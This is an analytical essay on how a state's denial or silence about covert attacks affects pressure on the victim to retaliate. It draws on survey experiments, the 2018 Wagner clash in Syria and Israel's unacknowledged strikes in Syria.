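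Both accounts probably apply to states, in different situations. The identity of the soldiers in Crimea was probably common knowledge among governments within days, so a Russian admission would mostly have changed what diplomats had to say to each other. After an unexplained fire at a chemical plant, officials, journalists and voters may all suspect the same country without knowing how widely others share the suspicion, so a formal claim would change much more. States have nothing like a family's power to shame a member who speaks up, so a government that breaks the silence mainly has to worry about what its rival will do next.

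### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show when silence would make a difference. Suppose the victim retaliates if

D + pA − C > 0

D is the benefit of discouraging future attacks by retaliating. A is what the victim loses by visibly backing down. C is the expected loss from the war that retaliation might start. The variable p runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the attack stands as a public challenge to the victim.

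Suppose D is 3 and A and C are both 8. The victim retaliates if 3 + 8p is greater than 8, so p must exceed 0.625. If the attacker claims the operation and p is 0.9, D + Ap − C is 2.2 and the victim retaliates. If the attacker denies the same operation and p is 0.4, the result is −1.8 and the victim holds back.

Now suppose D is 9, perhaps because the victim expects a series of attacks unless it responds. The total is 1 + 8p, which is positive even if p is zero, so the victim retaliates whatever the attacker says. If D goes back to 3 but C rises to 12, the total is negative even when p is 1, so the victim does nothing and the attacker could safely boast about the operation. Silence can change the outcome only if the deterrent value of retaliating does not outweigh the risk by itself, but does once the victim adds the full harm of backing down publicly. In symbols, the condition is D ≤ C <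 D + A.

Of the four mechanisms, the lack of a challenge and public doubt both lower p, and a smaller insult lowers A. Doubt may also raise C, because unconvinced allies will not share the risks of a war. A sign of restraint lowers D, because a victim that expects no further attacks has less to gain from deterring them.

The formula treats retaliation as all or nothing, but governments can expel diplomats, impose sanctions or carry out unacknowledged sabotage of their own. Silence may steer them towards one of these options without stopping them from responding.

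### Deniable and untouchable

A denial can limit what the victim's cabinet does even if no one in the cabinet believes it. A distinction that the philosophers Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou developed for conversation helps explain why. Berstler reviews the distinction in *Non-Epistemic Deniability*.

On their definition, a speaker has deniability for an act if, once she denies it, her listener's evidence is too weak to justify treating the act as a reason for a particular response. The denial need not be plausible, since the listener may think it very unlikely without knowing that it is false. A speaker is "untouchable" if responding in that way after her denial would be practically irrational for the listener, however much he knows. For example, a man may be certain that a colleague has just insulted him and still let it pass because she controls a grant he needs.

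Whether an attacker has either kind of protection depends on the audience and the response being considered. A state may have deniability with a foreign parliament that has seen no evidence, but none with the victim's own ministers. The evidence may be strong enough to justify expelling diplomats but not an air strike. Since the ministers know who did it, the attacker's only possible protection from them is being untouchable. To act, they would have to persuade a sceptical public, win allies' support and perhaps expose intelligence sources. The denial makes all of this harder, even though no minister believes it.

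The denial can also be irrelevant, since a nuclear-armed attacker may be untouchable whether it denies an attack or claims it, as in the example where C was 12. And an attacker can stop being untouchable without any new evidence, for instance if the victim builds up its forces or an election makes restraint more politically damaging. Dinges and Zakkou think it would be odd to call something deniability if it could come and go with the listener's incentives.

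Berstler thinks they overlook social norms, which can make it unacceptable to retaliate for something that everyone knows about. Colleagues may trade veiled insults for years because their workplace tolerates the insults but disapproves of anyone who answers one openly. In MIT's *Why bother with plausible deniability?*, she compares this to Cold War rivals who fought through proxies and, by doing so, showed each other that they would go no further. The collusion over Korea looks like a norm of this kind, although the two governments' strong interest in avoiding a war may be enough to explain it.

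### The clash in Syria, February 2018

On the night of 7 February 2018, several hundred pro-government fighters attacked a post in eastern Syria where American special forces were working with a Kurdish-led militia. Many of the attackers were Russian contractors from the Wagner Group, a private military company with close ties to the Kremlin. American officers contacted the Russian military over a telephone line kept open to avoid accidents, and the Russians said the men were not theirs. American aircraft and artillery then destroyed much of the force. Estimates of the Russian dead ranged from a handful to more than 200. The Russian government first said five Russian citizens might have died and later referred to dozens of killed and wounded, but maintained that they were not its soldiers. In April Jim Mattis, the US defence secretary, told a Senate committee that he had ordered the force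 destroyed after the Russians denied that it was theirs.

It was probably the deadliest encounter between Americans and Russians since the Cold War, and neither government treated it as a battle between their countries. That fits Carson's argument, but by disowning the men on the ground, Russia made it less risky for the United States to kill them. Afterwards, the denial probably made it easier for the Kremlin to let the matter drop, since it had no official casualties to avenge. In the formula, Russia's denial lowered C for the Americans and later p for Russia.

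The denial may not have been decisive. American forces were defending their own position and would probably have fired without it. Russia was also weaker than the United States in that part of Syria, so it had good reason to avoid a fight whatever it had said about the contractors.

### When silence invites the next attack

If silence makes it easier for a victim to do nothing, it also makes attacking less risky. An attacker that wrecks one factory and suffers no consequences may wreck another. The victim's leaders can foresee this, so every unanswered attack gives them more reason to respond to the next one. Suppose the attacker in the worked example keeps denying everything, so that p stays at 0.4, but repeated attacks raise D from 3 to 6. The total is now 1.2 and the victim retaliates. An attacker used to facing no consequences could easily fail to notice that its next attack would provoke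 retaliation.

Silence also carries political risks for the victim's leaders. Jessica Weeks, a reviewer in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, points out that leaders who act secretly can look weak or inattentive to the public, and that voters may feel deceived if the truth leaks. She was writing about leaders who hide their own interventions, but the problem is probably worse for a government that hides an attack on its own country. Carson concedes that covert action can make leaders look inactive when they are not. He replies that partial exposure helps, because hawks are easier to reassure if they learn from the press or a closed briefing that the president is doing something. His example is Reagan's barely secret arming of the Afghan resistance.

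An unacknowledged attack may also make a poor threat. O'Rourke questions whether a target should see covert action as a sign of resolve, since it is cheaper than open force, less likely to escalate and easier to abandon. In her count of Cold War attempts at regime change, the United States acted covertly eleven times as often as it acted openly. She argues that in most cases the stakes were too low to justify sending troops, and a target that understood this would have had less reason to be afraid. An attacker that admits nothing also finds it hard to say publicly what the victim must do to make the attacks stop. Such threats can still put pressure on a target, though. Cormac and Aldrich quote Frank Wisner, who ran the CIA's covert operations in the 1950s, saying of the campaign against President Sukarno of Indonesia that he wanted to hold Sukarno's "feet to the fire".

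John Schuessler, another reviewer, thinks Carson's theory works only for moderate stakes. The great powers fought secretly in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan because they could accept losing there, and he would not expect the same restraint in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. This corresponds to the case where D was 9. Dan Reiter, the third reviewer, adds that states also choose between covert and open intervention for military reasons. In late 1950 China needed a huge army to drive the Americans back from its border. It could not have hidden an army that size, so it sent the soldiers openly and called them volunteers.

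Carson's theory correctly accounts for 12 of the 16 interventions in his book, according to Schuessler, but all 16 took place in wars that had already begun. Schuessler suggests that the public may be too cautious in peacetime and too belligerent in wartime. If so, leaders face less pressure to retaliate after peacetime sabotage, and a denial can do less to reduce it. But an attack at home may make people angrier than a distant war does. Researchers can test this by describing a denied attack to people and asking how they want their government to respond.

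## Whether denying the obvious changes demands for retaliation

Since 2019, political scientists have run several experiments on this question, mostly with American respondents, and their results appear to conflict. A denial made people less willing to retaliate in some experiments but made no detectable difference in another. When researchers asked future army officers about deniable attacks, the officers were more likely to escalate. Part of the conflict arises because the teams changed different things in their scenarios and counted different responses as escalation.

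### Two sunken tankers

Bloch and McManus wrote two nearly identical versions of a fictional news report. In both, warships attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sank two of them, and independent observers said the attackers looked like Iranian naval vessels. Half the respondents read that Iran's foreign minister had claimed responsibility, and the other half read that the minister had denied any involvement.

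Everyone rated four responses: publicly condemning Iran, imposing sanctions, carrying out airstrikes, and declaring war and invading. Bloch and McManus combined the ratings into one scale from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more support for escalation. Among 954 people in September 2022, the denial lowered the score by nearly 14 points. Average support was 22 per cent lower for an airstrike and 19 per cent lower for war. These percentages are falls in the average rating on a five-point scale, not the share of respondents who changed their minds.

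The researchers also gave the story to 477 people with Qatar, a much friendlier country, as the attacker. In July 2023 they gave 492 new respondents a version in which Iran was again the attacker and the evidence was overwhelming. In this version, sailors on the tankers and on other ships recognised the vessels, Washington released satellite images showing that they came from Iran, and foreign governments and journalists produced evidence that Iran's leaders had ordered the attack.

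| | Iran, brief evidence | Qatar, brief evidence | Iran, overwhelming evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 954 | 477 | 492 |
| Fall in support for escalation after a denial (points out of 100) | 14 | 20 | 3 (not significant) |
| Fall that runs through doubt about who did it | 4.4 | 12.1 | 5.3 |
| Fall that runs through less worry about reputation | 3.0 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| Fall that runs through feeling less insulted | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.8 (not significant) |

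The last three rows come from mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief. Bloch and McManus asked respondents how sure they were of the attacker's guilt, how much America's reputation would suffer if it did nothing, and how insulted they felt. They then estimated how much the denial changed each answer and how strongly each answer correlated with support for escalation. In the first experiment, doubt accounted for 32 per cent of the fall in support, reputation for 22 per cent and insult for 10 per cent. When the attacker was Qatar, doubt accounted for 60 per cent, probably because people find a friendlier country's denial easier to believe.

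I trust the ranking more than the percentages. Bloch and McManus randomised the denial but not the beliefs, so an unmeasured attitude could explain both a respondent's doubts and her reluctance to bomb Iran. They also asked about retaliation before beliefs, and someone who has just opposed an airstrike has a motive to decide the culprit is uncertain. When they used a method that lets the three beliefs influence one another, the shares in the first experiment fell to 21, 18 and 6 per cent, in the same order.

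### How obvious the attack was

In the first two experiments, the only evidence against the attacker was one sentence about what the ships looked like, which Bloch and McManus acknowledge left room for doubt. Those scenarios are closer to what MI6 called "deniable" in 1964, meaning that a government is suspected on thin evidence, than to an open secret.

The third experiment comes much closer to an open secret, and in it the denial had less than a quarter of the effect it had in the first. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 1, which rules out an effect as large as the first experiment's but not a small one. The denial significantly reduced support for condemnation and sanctions. Its effect on support for airstrikes and war, the responses that matter most to the theory, was too small to distinguish from chance.

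In the right-hand column of the table, doubt accounts for a bigger fall than the denial produced overall, because something else pushed the other way. Among people equally sure of Iran's guilt, the denial raised support for escalation by almost 3 points, though this too could be chance. If the rise is real, some people who saw through the lie wanted to punish Iran for telling it, which is the opposite of what the insult mechanism predicts.

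Bloch and McManus conclude that "even a thin veneer of covertness reduces the escalation risk", which is too strong for attacks where the proof is public. In their defence, the third experiment gave people more evidence than a victim can normally publish, and they did meet a statistical standard, though a looser one than they had committed to in advance. They also ran the first and third experiments ten months apart on different people, so the evidence may not explain the whole gap between the results. Most real cases probably fall between the two experiments. For Americans judging an attack by a weaker country, a reasonable guess is that a denial lowers support for escalation by 3 to 14 points, with the lower end more likely as the evidence improves.

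### When the attacker is Russia

In 2023 the political scientists Costantino Pischedda and Andrew Cheon published a result less encouraging for attackers. In their scenario, Russia warns of unpredictable consequences if NATO keeps arming Ukraine, and then an explosion hits a NATO base in Poland that handles weapons for Ukraine. Intelligence agencies and independent analysts call Russia the likely culprit but do not rule out an accident. Some of the American respondents read that Russia claimed responsibility for the explosion, and others read that Russia denied it.

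The denial did not significantly change support for an airstrike or a war against Russia. But respondents were less likely to favour complying with the attacker's demands if nobody had claimed the attack, the two researchers reported in Political Violence at a Glance. In this scenario, Russia would have lost leverage by denying responsibility for the explosion, without becoming measurably safer from retaliation.

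This is surprising, because the explosion in the scenario could have been an accident, which should have made a denial more convincing. The most likely explanation is Russia's strength. Few Americans want to bomb a nuclear power over an explosion in Poland, whatever Moscow says, and if support for force is already low, a denial cannot lower it much. Bloch and McManus chose weaker attackers for their own study partly so that opinions about retaliation would vary, and they expect a smaller effect when the attacker is at least as strong as the victim. A strong attacker like Russia matches the case in the worked example above where C is 12 and the victim holds back even after an open claim.

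Two other differences may have contributed. The target was an allied country's territory rather than American ships, so respondents may have felt less need to defend their own country's reputation. Russia had also threatened NATO beforehand, so respondents could easily read the explosion as a message from Moscow, whether or not Moscow claimed responsibility. The experiment found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, but that does not prove there was none.

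### Why victims are surer than their allies

An attacker that wants to frighten its victim needs the victim to know who did it, but would prefer that other countries did not. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways*, asked how an attacker could achieve both when everyone has the same information. The usual answer is that the victim has secret intelligence it cannot share, but they doubt that this explains every case. After attacks on oil tankers in the Gulf of Oman in 2019, the Trump administration worked hard to persuade Japan and Germany, both close American allies, that Iran was responsible, but both said the evidence was insufficient.

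They attribute this to anger. Psychologists have found that angry people feel more certain, look for someone to blame, and pay less attention to evidence against what they already think. The victim's citizens are angrier than onlookers, so they should need less proof.

To test this, the three researchers surveyed 402 American adults in December 2019. Respondents read about a terrorist bombing with hundreds of casualties and saw a photograph of a wrecked building. In the story, intelligence and press reports pointed to the Sons of Freedom, a fictional group that wanted foreign troops out of its homeland, the fictional Ruritania. The researchers varied whether the bombing happened in the respondent's own country or abroad, and whether the group claimed it.

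When the group made no claim, 51 per cent of people whose own country had suffered the attack blamed the group with at least some confidence, compared with 34 per cent of people who read about a foreign country. The gap disappeared when the group claimed the bombing. Respondents from the target country were more likely to report anger as their main feeling (33 per cent against 20) and much less likely to report confusion (12 per cent against 27). Anger accounted for about a quarter of the difference in confident blame. Being less confused also seemed to matter, but its effect was no longer significant once the researchers analysed it alongside anger.

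The experiment is small, with about 100 people reading each version, and the researchers did not ask anyone about retaliation. They also asked about feelings last, so a respondent who had just blamed the group may have reported anger to match. Still, if the result holds up, refusing to claim an attack protects the attacker better abroad than in the country it attacked, which supports Bloch and McManus's expectation that doubt matters at least as much to third countries. The result would also mean that anger reduces doubt at home but leaves much of it, since only half of the respondents in the victim's own country were confident, even though intelligence agencies and the press had both named a suspect.

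Anger also makes people surer of who is responsible, though not necessarily more accurate. The researchers never specified who had planted the bomb, so they could not say whether angry respondents were better or worse at identifying the culprit. They worry that if an event was in fact an accident or the work of a rogue agent, an angry public could push its government into a dispute with the wrong country.

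### Future officers and deniable methods

Sukin and Hedgecock gave 735 cadets at West Point, the US army's academy, a scenario in which a small American force in Somalia is training local troops to fight pirates and terrorists. An attacker crosses the border and strikes the Americans in a coastal city, and the casualties are four US soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The attacker is the Iranian army, an insurgent group that Iran sponsors, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor, and it uses either conventional weapons or a cyberattack. Nobody in the scenario denies anything, but Sukin and Hedgecock treat the proxies and the cyberattacks as the deniable methods.

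Each cadet could choose one response, which was either an armed attack, a cyberattack or sanctions against a state or the insurgents, a denunciation, or doing nothing. A response counted as proportional if it used the same means against the same kind of target, and as escalation if it crossed a threshold from covert to overt. Answering a cyberattack with bombs was therefore escalation, as was retaliating against the sponsor of a proxy's attack.

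Of the cadets who read about a cyberattack, 40.7 per cent chose to escalate, compared with 5.0 per cent of those who read about an armed attack. When insurgents carried out the attack, 27.5 per cent chose to escalate, compared with 13.5 per cent when the Iranian army did. Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that deniability makes escalation more likely.

The coding accounts for some of this. If the Iranian army attacks with conventional weapons, bombing Iran is the proportional answer, and nothing on the list counts as escalation. An attack that starts on a low rung leaves more rungs above it. Sukin and Hedgecock think this is also true of real conflicts, but they recognise that it distorts the measurement, because even cadets who chose at random would appear to escalate more often after a cyberattack. They therefore compared the real answers with random ones. For attacks by Iranian-sponsored insurgents,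 the percentages were:

| | Milder response | Proportional response | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, random choice | 43 | 14 | 43 |
| Cyberattack, cadets' choices | 16 | 30 | 54 |
| Armed attack, random choice | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Armed attack, cadets' choices | 43 | 48 | 9 |

Random choice would produce a gap of 14 percentage points between the two kinds of attack, but the actual gap is 45 points, so the length of the list explains less than a third of it.

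That comparison shows the cadets were not guessing, but it does not show that a cyberattack made them want a harsher response. Suppose a cadet thinks bombing is the right response to any attack by insurgents. Sukin and Hedgecock's coding would count her as escalating after a cyberattack and as responding proportionally after an armed one, though she wanted the same thing both times. Many cadets may have thought this way. A third of those who read about a cyberattack chose an armed response, while only 12 per cent of those who read about an armed attack chose a cyber response.

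The findings about how severely the cadets wanted to retaliate do not depend on this coding. When the Iranian army attacked, 27 per cent wanted an armed strike on Iran. When the attackers were insurgents with known ties to Iran, only 7 per cent wanted one, although 71 per cent of the cadets given that version thought the ties were strong. When the story named no sponsor, 58 per cent guessed that a state was behind the insurgents, but 72 per cent wanted to retaliate against the insurgents and only 8 per cent against the suspected sponsor.

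The cadets' written explanations help show why. One wrote of the Iranian connection that "we cannot necessarily prove this", so America would seem in the wrong if it struck Iran. This answer fits the logic of deniability, but Sukin and Hedgecock say such answers were relatively rare. More typically, one cadet wanted to get the point across "in the safest manner" by hitting the insurgents, and another feared that attacking Iran would cause too much conflict in the long run. Sukin and Hedgecock interpret these answers as reasoning about deterrence. The cadets' vocabulary suggests that fairness mattered at least as much, since words built on "proportion" appeared 89 times and words built on "deter" 18 times.

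For a state considering a proxy, the lesson is narrower than the headline result suggests. The cadets mostly did not believe that Iran was innocent. They wanted to punish the attackers, and they had a target they could strike without starting a war with Iran.

### Proxies in other surveys and in real crises

Scott Williamson's *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability* (2023) used three surveys of Americans about hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors, covering more countries than the West Point study. Using a proxy modestly reduced how much respondents blamed the sponsoring state. But according to Sukin and Hedgecock's summary of the results, respondents wanted forceful retaliation against a proxy at least as much as against a state.

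Jonathan Wilkenfeld and colleagues studied real international crises in a 2022 article, *Escalation Management in Gray Zone Crises*. According to Sukin and Hedgecock, they found that crises involving proxies were more likely to escalate, even when the proxy's first move was nonviolent. Wilkenfeld and colleagues observe that most scholars assume the opposite, that a state uses proxies to run less risk than it would by acting itself.

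Crisis data record choices made by real governments, but nobody assigned the proxies at random. States may turn to proxies mainly in bitter, long-running rivalries that would have escalated anyway. A collection of crises also leaves out every proxy attack that the victim ignored, and those are the cases where deniability worked best. Bloch and McManus worry about the opposite bias, that leaders deny attacks mainly when they expect a denial to succeed, which would make denials look more effective than they are. Both biases are plausible, and the crisis record alone cannot show which is larger. The data give good reason to doubt that using a proxy is safe, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much difference a denial makes.

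### Words, methods and certainty

These studies measure at least three different things, and it is easy to confuse them because all three go by the name of deniability.

Bloch and McManus, like Pischedda and Cheon, varied only the accused government's spoken denial. The ships, the explosion and the evidence stayed the same.

Sukin and Hedgecock varied the method of attack. A proxy or a cyberattack changes who acted or how, as well as what the sponsor can say about it, so a respondent who is certain of the sponsor's guilt may still think the attack calls for a different response. To isolate the effect of deniability, researchers would have to keep the proxy in every version of the story and have Iran admit ordering the attack in one and deny it in another.

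*Responding to Uncertainty*, an earlier experiment the same two researchers published in 2023, varied how sure the victim's own government said it was. According to Bloch and McManus, respondents saw only a terse official statement, and the accused government did not respond. The stated level of certainty had a large effect on support for retaliation. The victim's leaders, not the attacker, control that statement, and they can lower the pressure on themselves by sounding less sure than they are. A denial may help them do so, because a cautious minister can point to it when he says that the investigation is still open.

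The teams also counted escalation differently. For Bloch and McManus it means support for a set of hostile responses, so a drop in support for sanctions counts as less escalation. For Sukin and Hedgecock it means a response that crosses a threshold relative to the attack, so a cyberattack that leads to one bombing raid on insurgents counts as escalation, while an armed attack by the Iranian army that leads to a bombing raid on Iran does not. One team can therefore report that denials reduce escalation and the other that deniability increases it without contradicting each other. Both teams asked about striking the attacking state, and in the brief-evidence experiments and the West Point survey, people were less keen to do so when the attack was deniable. Pischedda and Cheon's respondents, who were considering a strike on Russia, are the exception.

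Silence has received less attention than denial. Bloch and McManus deliberately left it out because they think governments under suspicion usually have to say something. A survey of 1,616 American adults did include it. Participants read that the government blamed an armed group for a fictional attack and that the group had denied responsibility, claimed it or stayed silent. Denials made people think the group was less guilty and reduced their trust in the government. An armed group is not a state, but if a foreign state's denial also makes citizens trust their own government less, it could make that government's next accusation harder to believe.

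### What a survey cannot reproduce

None of these surveys sampled the ministers and generals who decide whether to retaliate. Some political scientists think this matters less than it seems, because studies often find that officials and ordinary citizens react alike. Bloch and McManus expect reputation and insult to matter at least as much to officials as to voters, but doubt to matter less, because officials see the intelligence. Doubt was the largest factor in their first two experiments, and the insult effect vanished in the third, so the mechanism with the strongest support among the public should matter least to officials. If denials restrain leaders, they probably do so mostly through the voters, allies and legislators whom leaders have to persuade.

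Most cadets will become officers, so they are closer to the decision than a general sample is. Junior officers make choices about small clashes like the one in the scenario, but they do not decide whether to bomb Iran. Cadets are also more hawkish on average than civilians.

A survey also leaves out the politics, because each respondent reads a paragraph and answers alone, without knowing what anyone else thinks. The argument about open challenges depends on people knowing what others know, and on an opposition leader being able to publicly call the government weak. This kind of experiment can show that a denial leaves individuals less certain, but not whether it stops a crowd from forming. Bloch and McManus also did not ask whether respondents would vote against a president who did nothing, which is the pressure leaders are supposed to fear.

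Real attacks also produce far stronger feelings than fictional ones. Pischedda and colleagues point out that researchers could not ethically make people as angry as a real bombing does. Anger was the most common reaction among Americans to the attacks of 11 September 2001, both at the time and a year later. If anger makes people certain, a denial will probably sway the public less after a real attack than it sways people in a survey, and the experiments overstate its effect.

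The respondents in the experiments on denial were Americans, whose armed forces are the strongest in the world. Bloch and McManus checked whether hawks, nationalists or people who distrust the media reacted differently to a denial. Only 3 of the 15 comparisons were statistically significant, with no consistent pattern, and they take this as a reason to expect similar results in other countries. It is a weak reason, because two of the three experiments had about 500 people and would have missed all but large differences, and because Estonians and Poles differ from Americans less in temperament than in what would happen if their country struck Russia. Bloch and McManus think the effect of a denial would be smaller if the victim were a weaker country, which would make the American figures a poor guide to most of Europe.

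The closest evidence that extends beyond the United States is Erik Lin-Greenberg's survey of political elites in the United States, Singapore and India, which found that they judged how serious a military action was partly by how visible it was. According to Sukin and Hedgecock, this means that two attacks that do the same damage can count as different levels of provocation if one is easier to deny. The survey supports part of the theory among these officials, though they could see an attack as less serious and still choose to retaliate.

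Each of these scenarios also involves a single attack, so respondents have no earlier denial to remember and no reason to expect another explosion. Repeated attacks strengthen the case for retaliating, as in the worked example, and a denial may lose force once people have heard it several times. But the victim's public could also get used to mysterious explosions and stop asking its government to respond.

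## Israel's silence over its strikes in Syria

In September 2007 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Syria and said nothing, in the hope that Syria would be less likely to retaliate if nobody claimed the attack. Israel went on to strike targets in Syria for years, silently at first and later quite openly. Over the same period the Syrian government went from stable to nearly defeated, recovered, and finally fell. Researchers can therefore compare claimed and unclaimed attacks by one country on the same neighbour, though Israel's openness and Syria's strength often changed at the same time.

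### Leaving Assad a way out

In March 2007 agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into the Vienna home of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission and copied about three dozen photographs from his computer. The photographs showed a plutonium reactor at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert, with North Korean workers on the site. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) reconstructs what followed from interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials. George W. Bush declined to bomb the reactor because the CIA had found no other parts of a weapons programme. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, decided to act alone.

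Many Israeli officials thought Syria would be less likely to retaliate if the attack drew little attention. President Bashar al-Assad had not reported the reactor to the International Atomic Energy Agency, as his treaty obligations required, so he had his own reason to keep the matter quiet. Psychologists who had profiled Assad for the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) argued that he might not retaliate if Israel did not corner him by claiming credit. Security officials called this leaving him a "zone of denial".

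Israel's leaders were not sure that silence would keep Syria from retaliating. Ehud Barak, the defence minister, wanted to wait until the army was ready for a Syrian response, and he and Olmert wrote a warning into the cabinet resolution that the strike could lead to war. On the night of 5 September, eight aircraft destroyed the reactor, killing at least ten workers and perhaps as many as three dozen.

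The next day Syria's state news agency announced that Israeli planes had entered the country's airspace, dropped munitions in an empty area and fled from Syrian air defences. Three weeks later Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building, and that Syria reserved the right to retaliate, though not necessarily "bomb for bomb". His ambassador to the United Nations still insisted that the planes had bombed nothing.

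Syria itself named Israel within a day of the strike. Israel's silence let Assad lie about what the planes had hit, which mattered more to him than who had sent them. Andrew Tabler, a Syria expert who was in Damascus at the time, told Makovsky that Syrians believed the government's version.

Israel also briefed Egypt and Jordan and urged their leaders not to comment, and Olmert flew to Moscow to brief the Russians. Vice-President Dick Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's role, but Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, who was negotiating with North Korea, opposed this and prevailed. The Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* contrasts the near-total lack of foreign criticism with the outcry in 1981, when Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor and announced it. By staying silent, Israel also avoided having to offer a legal justification for the strike in Syria.

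The raid was also meant to impress Iran, and Cormac and Aldrich argue that its deterrent value depended on people not believing Israeli denials. In practice, Israel mostly avoided denying anything. Officials refused to discuss the subject, and the military censor kept Israeli newspapers from confirming it.

### "According to foreign reports"

Israeli journalists have to submit reports on sensitive security matters to a military censor before publication. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, the censor barred Israeli media after the 2007 strike from giving details of Israel's role unless they attributed the details to foreign sources. An Israeli editor who learned something from an Israeli officer therefore had to leave it out until a foreign newspaper printed it.

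The formula kept a well-known fact from becoming an official one, so a Syrian diplomat could not cite an Israeli newspaper as proof that Israel had admitted the attack. When Makovsky's article appeared in September 2012, Gabi Ashkenazi, who had been chief of staff during the raid, told a conference in Tel Aviv that he had read about it in the newspaper that morning. He claimed not to know what it referred to and added that "one shouldn't discuss everything", according to the Jewish Ledger (2012).

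Israeli papers kept their habit of citing foreign reports even after the order against describing the 2007 strike was lifted. In 2018, when they could describe the operation, Calcalist's *Israel Confirms 2007 Attack on Syrian Nuclear Reactor* still wrote that parts of it had taken place "according to foreign reports" in European hotels.

### Why Israel admitted the raid in 2018

American officials had ended most of the secrecy in April 2008, when they briefed Congress on the reactor. Israel waited until 21 March 2018, when the censor lifted the order and the IDF released documents and cockpit footage.

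Israeli leaders presented the admission as a warning. AFP's *Israel admits 2007 Syrian 'nuclear reactor' strike for first time* (2018) reported that the intelligence minister, Yisrael Katz, said the raid should serve as a lesson to Iran. The air force commander argued that the strike had proved right because the Islamic State group later overran the region where the reactor had stood.

But Iran had known for ten years that Israel bombed al-Kibar, so deterrence alone does not explain why Israel acknowledged the strike in 2018. JTA (2018) noted that Israeli media partly attributed the lifting of the ban to books by Olmert and Barak, who had disagreed over the timing of the strike. The War Zone's *Israel Details Long Secret Raid On Syrian Nuclear Reactor* (2018) also listed domestic rivalries among the causes, along with the war in Syria and the renewed argument over Iran's nuclear programme.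 Once the two men were about to publish competing accounts, the government had little left to protect by staying silent. Speaking also carried little risk, because Assad had by then survived seven years of civil war only with Russian and Iranian help.

### A campaign designed to stay below war

By 2018, the al-Kibar strike was a small part of what Israel was not admitting to in Syria. In January 2013, nearly two years into the civil war, Israeli aircraft hit a convoy that was reportedly carrying anti-aircraft missiles to Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed movement in Lebanon. It was the first strike in what the IDF came to call the campaign between the wars. Shelah and Valensi (2023) trace the campaign's history in *The Campaign between Wars at a Crossroads*, written for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a research institute in Tel Aviv. Shelah had sat on the Israeli parliament's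 defence committee for most of the period.

The IDF's campaign in Syria at first aimed to stop advanced weapons from reaching Hezbollah. From 2017 it also aimed to keep Iran and its allied militias from building bases there. The IDF had to do this without starting a war. In its published strategy of 2015, it combined covert action, which it valued mainly as a way to avoid escalation, with occasional open strikes to show the limits of Israel's patience. Gadi Eisenkot, the chief of staff who issued the strategy, later wrote that getting drawn into a war would mean the doctrine had failed.

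Israel's silence was aimed at governments that might feel obliged to respond to its strikes, but it needed to coordinate with Russia. After Russian forces arrived in Syria in September 2015, Israel set up a channel with Moscow to avoid clashes between the two air forces. Moscow tolerated strikes that did not threaten Assad's survival. Israeli officers were therefore discussing with Russia operations that their own government would not confirm to Israelis.

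### How the silence wore away

Israeli officials began hinting at Israel's role almost immediately. A few days after the January 2013 strike, Barak reinforced the threat behind it by recalling Israel's warnings about weapons for Hezbollah and saying, "When we say something, we mean it." Syria admitted that Israel had attacked but disputed the target. With its army busy with the civil war, it did not respond.

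In April 2016, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told soldiers on the Golan Heights that Israel had carried out dozens of strikes in Syria to keep advanced weapons from Hezbollah. He gave no dates or targets, so he confirmed the campaign without confirming any single attack. His statement made the threat to Hezbollah more explicit but gave Syria no particular strike to respond to.

In March 2017 Syria fired missiles at Israeli jets, setting off sirens in Israel. This led the IDF to confirm that its aircraft had been attacking targets in Syria. That August the retiring air force commander, Amir Eshel, told the newspaper Haaretz that Israel had struck arms convoys nearly a hundred times in five years. He probably wanted the air force to get credit for a long campaign that the public knew little about.

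The exchanges of 2018 did much more damage to the policy of silence, because Israel was now hitting Iranians directly. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reported that the IDF had taken care not to target them in the early years.

- In February Israel attacked Iranian and Syrian positions after an Iranian drone crossed the border, and Syrian anti-aircraft fire brought down an Israeli F-16. The jet crashed inside Israel, which made silence impossible. Shelah and Valensi write that Russian commanders on the ground were encouraging Syria's firmer response.
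- In April a strike on the T-4 air base killed seven Iranians. Israel did not claim it, but Russia publicly said that Israeli jets were responsible.
- In May Iran's Quds Force, which runs its operations abroad, fired rockets at the Israeli-held Golan. Israel openly announced a large attack on Iranian positions in Syria. Shelah and Valensi describe about 20 rockets as a response to the Israeli bombardment, while Eisenkot counted more than 30 and put them first.
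- In September a Syrian missile aimed at Israeli jets shot down a Russian surveillance plane, killing 15 people. The IDF admitted that its aircraft had been attacking nearby and expressed sorrow. Moscow blamed Israel and supplied Syria with S-300 anti-aircraft missiles over Israel's objections.

Neither account of the May exchange shows Iran reacting to an Israeli announcement. According to Eisenkot, Iran fired after an unclaimed strike had killed its men, and Israel spoke up only once the exchange was public. Shelah and Valensi say an unusually large Israeli attack provoked the rockets.

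### The general who wanted some credit

On 11 January 2019, days before he retired, Eisenkot gave an interview published as The New York Times' *The Man Who Humbled Qassim Suleimani* (2019). "We struck thousands of targets without claiming responsibility or asking for credit," he said. According to Pulse Nigeria's reprint, he said the cabinet had unanimously agreed in January 2017 to let him attack the Iranian build-up, after which Israeli strikes became near-daily. The air force dropped 2,000 bombs in 2018. Radio Farda reported that Israeli media called the disclosures "unprecedented".

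Within days Netanyahu publicly confirmed a strike near Damascus airport. Later that month air defences intercepted an Iranian rocket heading towards a crowded Israeli resort, and the IDF announced its retaliation in real time on Twitter. According to *Lifting the veil* (Wermenbol, 2019), Katz said Israel was speaking openly because it was intensifying its attacks. The motives were probably mixed. Israel had an election in April, and Netanyahu, who was also defence minister, stood to gain from looking tough on Iran. Eisenkot was leaving a job in which his main achievement had not been officially acknowledged, and he went into politics a few years later.

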